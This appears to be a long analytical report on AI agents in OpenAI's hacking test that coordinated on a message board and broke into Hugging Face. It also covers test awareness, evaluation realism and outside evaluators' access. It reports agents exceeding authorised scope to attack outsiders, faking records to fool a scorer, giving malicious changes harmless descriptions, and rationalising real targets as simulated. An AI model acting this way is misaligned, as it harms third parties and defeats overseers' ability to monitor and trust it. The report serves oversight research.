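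The team needed three visits to get this far. On the first, it worked with about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second, the team picked out 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to their writers. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, selected only because the agent had used the board. The team sampled 100 messages from the board, and its software found the exact action behind 93 of them.

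The change in how OpenAI chose the transcripts matters as much as the larger number. A search for signs of a break-in mostly finds agents that took part in one, and it can't show how many others were on the board but did not take part.

### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. All or nearly all of the agents in the attack had started with such a task. They were clearly told to use only the specified flaw, and were told that any other approach would fail. They therefore had no instruction or permission to attack an outside company.

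However, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. They included these targets unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is usable. An agent given one of these tasks had no permitted way to complete it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that impossible tasks drove agents to look widely for ways to cheat. The search led the agents to a software store that OpenAI's agents shared, where they noticed one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets that let them run for days, so the agents had time to organise.

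The investigators didn't test this explanation by experiment, and it is hard to test by comparison because they selected agents that had used the board. The 1,200 or so agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and the transcripts don't show what the others did when they got stuck. Even without rerunning any agents, it would help to know whether those with impossible tasks made up more than 30% to 40% of the agents on the board.

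About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with the filters that block hacking requests turned off for the test. If training had made the research model unusually persistent, that could have had the same effect as an instruction to persist, but it would not appear in the prompt. In the published account, OpenAI removed some details of how it trained and used this model.

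### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 began the exploration that produced the main message board. It had concluded that the flaw in its task could never give it the flag, and it noticed that other agents might be working on similar problems. In its first message, it asked them for ideas. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours.

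The agents soon had a general way to work out the correct flags. They didn't simply submit them, because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed at once. Instead, they spent days on large joint projects to get past the check they expected. Their mistaken inference from a research paper thus influenced what they did more than much of what OpenAI had told them.

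The attack grew out of these projects. PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face, and on 10 July another agent found some. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. By then 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them took part. A large share of the runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

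### What the reasoning showed about motive

In July, The Decoder reported OpenAI's account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. The agents' reasoning supported a different explanation. The investigators used AI models to label the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason the agent gave for joining | Agents out of 100 |
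|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or the records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

The agents gave between three and four reasons each on average, so identifying a main motive takes some interpretation. The AI models labeled learning about the scorer as the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. The team had no time to check these labels in detail, and it considers the two motives hard to separate. For example, some agents looked through old records for clues about the scorer. It seems fairly safe to conclude that most of the agents wanted to get a pass on OpenAI's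 test, but it is less clear exactly how they thought Hugging Face would help. JAN183411, a leading agent in the attack, said little more than that it hoped old logs might contain something new and that it could help the other agents.

The evidence that agents knew they were out of bounds is more consistent. The investigators ran classifiers on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described what they were doing as unintended. They saw no case of an agent deciding that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." These findings make it hard to explain the attack as a general misunderstanding of the instructions.

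A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but stopped short of restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third was able to email the owner of a private dataset but asked the board for permission first. The agent that had found the stolen login details vetoed the email as social engineering, and it was never sent. The agents could evidently apply an ethical limit when they raised one, even during a break-in, though this rarely changed what they did.

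Agents almost never considered reporting the attack to a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that did, and none of them reported it. Some wrote that it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Nobody has tested whether naming a contact in the prompt would have made agents more likely to report the attack, although it would be one of the easiest changes to try.

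The investigators found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but rarely and only weakly about deceiving people. Agents altered their records in about 7% of the transcripts, seemingly to fool the scorer. The clearest attempts to mislead people were the harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious changes.

### Whose initiative was it?

"Provoked by circumstances" fits the agent that started the board reasonably well. That agent had an impossible task, and nobody had suggested that it contact other agents. An agent that arrived on 11 July, by contrast, found hundreds of others already at work and handing out jobs. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent, PHASEONE[big]. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave both the circumstances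 and the other agents as reasons to continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions. Wijk and colleagues report a researcher's remark that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with others in certain cases, which could explain why they joined in so readily. If so, some of what looks like initiative was agents following instructions from a source they shouldn't have obeyed. But at least one agent noted that its task didn't tell it to help the others and that the board was therefore risky.

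The behaviour hardest to attribute to OpenAI's prompt is agents helping others at the risk of their own chances of passing. Some experiments on the board could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them and benefit only the others. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A's score was probably lost and that the result would save hundreds. KAM1196A appears to have run the experiment. An agent that gives up its remaining chance of passing is doing more than looking for a better way to reach the goal OpenAI set. But KAM1196A did this because another agent asked, and it had reason to think it had little chance of passing anyway.

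The answer also depends on whether the agents are judged individually or as a group. Most individual agents took up an idea that another had already posted. But each of those other agents was also a copy of an OpenAI model, and no person had suggested any of these ideas. An evaluator who excuses each agent because another prompted it cannot explain how the attack by 700 agents started.

The 700 attackers are not 700 independent results, because each agent that joined changed what the next one read. In the wholesaler's test, by contrast, each run is separate. Chance may have mattered a good deal, since a different board that agents had set up about five hours earlier attracted far less use. A proper changed-prompt test would therefore have to rerun whole populations of agents, some with solvable tasks and some without a way to communicate.

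The investigation addresses part of the criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*, since there was no leading prompt and many of the claims come with counts. However, it has no comparison condition, and AI models chose many of the anecdotes. The investigators' term "altruism" is best read as describing agents that accepted a setback to their own task, while the reasons they did so remain unsettled.

### AI analysts and missing experiments

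Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The three people read many board messages and selected parts of the transcripts, and checked what they could.

The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, wrote that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

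Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which was the more worrying fault for questions of initiative. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change under a bland description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. This treated a suggestion from fellow attackers as permission. Hjalmar Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

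The investigators warn that the anecdotes may make the agents look better-intentioned or better coordinated than they were. They noticed no specific lie from Sol, which had taken part in the attack, but could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. A shared bias in how the analysts describe motives is harder to measure than ordinary monitor errors, particularly when the people checking the analysts' work find the material hard to interpret.

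The team also couldn't run the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers had no access either. This may well have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most informative experiments. Nobody could give the model a solvable version of the same task, tell it that no one would check how it had obtained the flag, or give it a way to alert a person. Sol was available, but tests on Sol would provide little evidence about the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the attackers.

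The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreed questions covered only the motives behind the misbehaviour, although METR had earlier argued, according to The Decoder, that an investigation of this kind should also establish how training and deployment had produced those motives.

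The missing training records bear directly on whether the agents acted on their own initiative. Wijk and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If training had rewarded runs that benefited from such boards, the agents in July may have been repeating something they had learned. This is speculation, and only the training records could confirm or exclude it.

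### The objection to OpenAI's terms

Critics said OpenAI had kept too much control. The Indian Express reported that the company dictated the terms, limited the investigation to the week of the attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) made the same complaint in a letter to OpenAI in September, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the investigation "incomplete and limited in scope". The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so "a week" fairly describes what the team could study.

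OpenAI also used its right to redact, citing intellectual property. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 raw passages of reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased others. Readers can therefore judge a motive from an agent's exact words in only a few cases.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams objected more broadly that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony.

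METR's investigators write that the organization depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they didn't want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They say these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions on the questions they were allowed to address. They point out that OpenAI twice invited them back, answered their questions and supplied more data when they asked. They took no payment apart from the free computing credits. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

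This is a good defence of the findings, because the third visit gave the team nearly all the relevant activity for the week and the simple rule OpenAI had used to select it. It is a weaker defence of the terms, because OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. After that visit, the investigators had not yet discovered the altered records and had transcripts covering about 30% of the activity. They got the rest because OpenAI chose to share it.

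## Realistic test conditions, and agents that recognise a test

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, often with an impossible task and days to spend on it. Their behaviour is evidence about agents in ordinary use only to the extent that the test resembled ordinary use. It also matters whether they would have acted differently if they hadn't known it was a test.

### What makes a test realistic

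Suppose a hospital wants to know whether it can leave an agent to reorder surgical gloves. A realistic test would have a messy task, with 40 boxes in the stock record but only four on the shelf. The instructions would be ordinary, such as "we're low on gloves, can you sort it out?", rather than the page of rules and scored objective of a typical test. The agent would use the live internet, where the supplier has redesigned its website since last week. It would have real permissions, including a working payment card, and real users, such as a nurse who replies two hours late and has changed her mind about the size. Its actions would also have consequences, so the hospital would have to pay if it ordered 40,000 boxes.

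Few tests have all six features, and which ones matter depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Mess matters most for testing whether the agent can do the job, and METR's time-horizon tasks have fairly little of it. Permissions and instructions matter more for testing whether the agent will stay within its authority. For example, an agent can't overspend without a working payment card. Some features are also hard to separate. Connecting an agent to the live internet usually exposes it to real people and gives its actions real consequences.

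### Four ways to observe an agent

| Setting | What the evaluator gains | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | Conditions are the same every time, and mistakes harm nobody | The surroundings are sparse, and a model can easily tell it is a test |
| Simulated workplace | The agent meets users, websites and permissions that look real, without real harm | The simulator invents details, may contradict itself and varies between runs |
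| Live-internet test | The agent meets real websites and people, and things happen that nobody planned | The internet changes between runs, and mistakes can hurt strangers |
| Deployment records | The work, the users and the frequency of misbehaviour are all real | Nobody controls the conditions, and any harm has already happened |

In a simulated workplace, a second AI model generates everything the agent encounters, including command outputs and messages from colleagues. The results depend heavily on the design. When Anthropic simulated hacking challenges that no agent could solve within the rules, Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs. In a similar simulation at AISI, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the same model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in only 1% of runs. Some of the gap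 is probably because Anthropic's figure includes other acts, such as faking an identity. Anthropic's simulator also tried to draw out bad behaviour, and the company advises caution about the absolute rates.

Deployment records can contain behaviour that no evaluator thought to test. Anthropic cites MJ Rathbun, an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The incident was real, but a single case can't show how often agents do this, and nobody can rerun it with a politer rejection to see whether the agent would act differently.

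OpenAI has tried to combine the realism of deployment records with the safety of a simulation. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the method. For agents, OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 and simulated the tool calls. To check the realism of the simulated traffic, it had GPT-5.2 judge whether samples looked like tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as test-like, compared with almost 100% for SWE-Bench, a standard set of programming tasks. In an even mix of real and simulated traffic, a "test" label would therefore be right about 49% of the time, no better than chance. A stronger model might notice more, as might one that is acting inside the simulation and can probe it.

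### AISI's 122 runs

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The data came from a routine test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a cyber range, a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing a new range with an existing one and had carried out 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations.

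| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

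AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access for downloading tools, so they didn't have to break out of anything to get online. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt contributed by leading the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope, but some agents overstepped even with correct instructions. No prompt specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because AISI had not been sure that models with alignment training needed to be told.

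Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%, but these rates are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The other five models never overstepped, but this is weak evidence that they wouldn't. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that oversteps in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of not overstepping in nine runs.

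This permissive setting was only partly realistic. The internet, the maintainer and the possible damage were real, but the task was an artificial hacking challenge, and UK AISI points out that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would target strangers during a routine task such as reordering gloves. It is better evidence about settings where people run unfiltered agents on very hard technical problems, which at present probably means evaluators and the developers' own research teams. The permissive design also suited AISI's original question of what a capable attacker could do with these models.

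### Tests that were more real than intended

AISI's staff at least knew that the internet was live. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, the prompts told the agents that they had no internet access, and the people running the tests thought so too. A misconfiguration had left the connection open. All four happened in hacking tests that the same outside partner had built, and Anthropic describes the outcomes:

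- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An internal research model gained access to an outside system, but later recognised the name of a real company and stopped.
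- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its own target out of reach and tried eight times to abandon the task. The command for giving up didn't work, and the agent went on to enter an outsider's machine.

Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the Opus 4.6 incident. A later scan of about 481 million found nothing else as severe. Other companies have had similar problems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a notice from Meta about a misconfigured outside hacking test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and an NBC News report that a Google model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* also names the Chinese company Moonshot AI among developers that have disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour.

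The agents' prompts had misinformed them, which partly excuses Opus 4.7. It wrote that the company was real but assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise, so its important mistake was about permission. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Opus 4.7 wrote this, with edits. Adding a registration record from a long-established business made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate of action against the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining action was only reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

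Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this. The company has since said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from what the model wrote. Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only three cases, about 1%.

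Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. With extra evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Telling the model outright that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

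Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the AISI incident. In a long run, the scaffold periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary. The team edited the summary from just before the attack. With 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that attacking would harm someone, but it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's separate replays of the same incident, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of cases, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

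Some of the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated were plainly bad. It cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which many human programmers use, and sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the surroundings were fake. It also argued that no responsible exercise would send an agent after a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. Every invalid reason the team catalogued favoured carrying on. The team calls this motivated reasoning, and the one-sidedness is good evidence for it. But all of these replays were simulations, so Mythos 5 was now correct when it called its surroundings fake. A replay can show how Mythos 5 responds to added evidence, but it can't fully recreate the original situation.

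### Two kinds of recognition

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, can distort results in either direction. An agent that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if real people could get hurt, so the test overstates misbehaviour. The test can also understate misbehaviour, because an agent may behave better than usual if it suspects someone is testing its conduct. A simulated hacking challenge can produce both effects, even in a single run.

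Evaluators usually look for awareness of being tested with a monitor that reads the chain of thought, and they have to define what counts as awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues separate runs in which the model only raises the possibility of a simulation from runs in which it goes on to treat that as true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses the category "verbalised metagaming", which covers written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. For example, an agent repairing an invoice program is metagaming if it writes that the grader probably checks only the final total, and oversight gaming if it then types the expected total into the program without fixing the fault.

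Another method is to ask the model what the task is for. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 considered in its chain of thought that it might be in an alignment test (a test of its conduct) in 2% of runs. When the team asked afterwards about the task's purpose, it identified an alignment test in 45%. Some of that gap may be awareness that the model hadn't written down. But asking about a purpose also prompts the model to look for one, and it may have worked out the answer only then. Anthropic found that the wording of such questions changes the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of replies, and in 27% when told that its reply was a private note that operators wouldn't read.

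### How often models recognise tests

The problem predates these incidents. METR found in 2025 that GPT-5 sometimes recognised its tasks as tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recalls that Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at knowing when it was in a test, which made it hard to tell whether the model was well aligned or behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. In an experimental OpenAI training run studied with Apollo Research, the rate of written evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during training.

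Forkast reports Apollo's 2026 results for two OpenAI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview. That figure was higher in scenarios about topics such as resisting shutdown. The remaining 2026 figures come from AISI's simulated hacking challenges.

| Model | What the evaluator counted | Rate |
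|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (a checkpoint) | Wrote about being in an alignment test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Wrote about being in an alignment test | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Privately considered that it might be in a test | about 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Wrote that it might be in an alignment test | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stated that its tool outputs were fabricated | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stated that its tool outputs were fabricated | 89% |

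These rates, including Sol's 16% and 24%, come from different tests and definitions, so they don't form a trend. The drop from 43% to 16% in Apollo's tests could mean that Sol was less suspicious than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, or that it was equally suspicious but wrote about it less.

Models' awareness that they may be in a test makes AISI's comparison of them hard to interpret. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated runs, whereas the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment. Astra's rate of 32% may overstate how often it would do this on the real internet, because it usually stated, correctly, that its tool outputs were fabricated.

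Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the agent wrote that it was in a simulation. That seems right, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real people. Astra's attacks were also outside its instructions, whether or not anyone could get hurt. Still, the 32% is not a forecast of how often Astra would make such attacks in a real test.

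### When the agent doesn't mention it

Test awareness that the agent doesn't write down is a bigger problem than awareness it does. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 of 100 runs, and in 16 of the others it writes that it is being tested. If the evaluator excludes those 16, the rate of misbehaviour is 10 in 84, or about 12%. Suppose the agent also recognised the test in 34 more runs, wrote nothing about it and behaved well for that reason. That leaves 50 runs in which it didn't recognise the test, and it misbehaved in 20% of those, twice the rate across all 100 runs.

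The chain of thought looks the same in both cases. The 20% figure also rests on the assumption that the runs in which the agent recognised the test were otherwise like the rest. This is doubtful, because an agent probably recognises the most contrived scenarios first.

METR (2026) observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. If future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. By this reasoning, a very good result isn't reassuring, even if the model really has improved. This follows from the problem of silent awareness, which METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't resolve.

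### Realism, changed prompts and internal activity

More realistic tests remove clues, such as a simulated colleague whose messages read as if a language model wrote them, but they can't make an agent accept that its surroundings are real. Mythos 5 was on the actual internet when it wrote of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in internal deployment traffic. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards concluding they are in a simulation when they are uncertain, because so many of their training environments are simulations. Realism can also make tests less safe, as AISI's live internet connection let the agents reach strangers. AISI is now adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring, which should make its tests safer but may give agents new clues that they are being tested.

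An evaluator can measure how much an agent's awareness of being tested matters by running the same task with signs that it is a test and with signs that it is real. Anthropic did something similar with its internal research model, replaying the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company and stopped. Without any added statement, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that its surroundings were real, it backed off every time, and when they began it with a statement that the surroundings were simulated, it never did. The model's belief about whether its surroundings were real clearly affected what it did, whereas Mythos 5 carried on despite all but the bluntest statements.

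Changing the prompt is a less convincing remedy. Anthropic replayed runs with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. The runs in these incidents lasted hundreds or thousands of actions. Comparing prompts also fails if the agent doesn't believe the added text, and a model that has seen many simulations presented as real has some reason to doubt it.

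Of the three approaches, only studying a model's internal activity looks directly for awareness the model hasn't written down. Anthropic used one tool that turns this activity into a paragraph of plain language and another that measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. It asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said no and continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The plain-language tool gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of these answers, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

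Ten in 210 is under 5%, so either the model seldom rationalised in a form the tool can detect, or the tool misses most cases. The tool can also invent content, and Anthropic still trusts it less than chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions. Evaluators could find out how much these tools miss by trying them on runs in which the prompt openly says that the task is a test, since they would then know what the model has been told even if it never mentions it.

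## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and publish

Outside evaluators generally see only what a developer shares with them, and many can publish only what it approves. Both limits affect what evaluators can conclude and what readers can check. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could trace most of what happened on the message board because OpenAI chose to give them more transcripts than it had planned.

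### How access limits a conclusion

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish access to the model, access to information about it, and time to use both. They note that evaluators often get little of any of these, which makes the evaluators' results less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

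An evaluator who can test only the public model can't say much about the model the developer's own staff use, which may be stronger. In 2026, for example, the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model put the company's rate of progress at 1.7 times its earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which could include models Anthropic had not released, got 1.9.

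Safeguards also change the result. Suppose an agent completes 5 of 50 hacking tasks with the developer's filters on and 30 with them off. The first result is a better guide to what an ordinary customer could do with the agent, and the second to what could happen if someone bypassed the filters or the developer ran the agent internally without them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups testing for hacking and biological risks have had access to versions with and without safeguards, and several others have had direct access to chains of thought.

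Evaluators who see only summaries of the reasoning, or only transcripts the company picked, can rule out less, because the evidence of misbehaviour may be in the part they didn't get.

Even full access to a model doesn't show how the company trained it, hence the checklist that METR sent OpenAI about GPT-5.

### Who approves the report

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information includes the contract's terms and the outputs of any model, or version of a model, that isn't publicly available at the time of publication. A tester who studied a version without safeguards could therefore still need OpenAI's consent to publish the results long after the ordinary version was released. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidence after two years, except for trade secrets.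 OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed this kind of approval. OpenAI had given METR the final model, its raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A reader who trusts METR can accept that OpenAI didn't interfere, but can't know what OpenAI would have done if METR had found something alarming.

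With Anthropic, METR has more often reviewed the company's own risk reports. For its October 2025 review, METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) again had the unredacted report for a March 2026 review, so it could comment on what Anthropic had removed. The report METR reviewed in May 2026 relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, but Anthropic published only a summary of the results. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence, and a company does not have to justify redacting evidence that was never in its report.

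The terms of METR's engagements have varied a good deal. The report dates in the table come from METR's *Updates* and METR's *Featured Research*.

| Engagement | Dates and length | What the evaluators could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation | Report of 7 August 2025 | The model, its reasoning, answers to the checklist | OpenAI reviewed the report, which leaves out some details |
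| Review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Report of 28 October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, written answers, interviews | METR commented on Anthropic's redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | 16 February to 16 March 2026, four weeks | Internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | Companies could redact their own information but not veto the report |
| Review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Report of 12 March 2026 | Unredacted report and other material | METR commented on Anthropic's redactions |
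| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Report of 26 June 2026 | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Pilot inside OpenAI, with Redwood | 21 July to 11 August 2026, three weeks | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose it |
| Hugging Face investigation, with Redwood | Six days over three visits, report of 26 August 2026 | Over a thousand raw transcripts | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
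| Assessment at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October 2026, eleven weeks | Internal research data, results of unreleased models, interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose it |

### The Frontier Risk Report

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed companies instead of individual models because the report was about the agents that companies run internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were improving.

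METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts could be published. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication. METR did not need their approval, but it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments. METR describes the lack of a company veto as a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements.

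Any company in METR's pilot could leave before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not have disclosed that the company had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and left. If companies with embarrassing results are the most likely to leave, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole. METR has said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it gives companies' ability to leave without disclosure as one of the reasons.

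METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

### The pilot inside OpenAI

In July 2026 METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on site using OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring and security of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

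OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose whether it had done so. Readers therefore can't tell from the summary whether it leaves out anything important, including the most serious finding.

A detailed account of how to evade a monitor could help someone do it, which is a good reason to keep some of this private. That reason becomes weaker once OpenAI has fixed the faults. An independent check of the fixes would show whether the safeguards now work and whether the evaluators could safely publish more.

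In October, OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. But the July pilot had not given METR and Redwood that right, though both groups expect more transparency in future evaluations.

### The assessment at Anthropic

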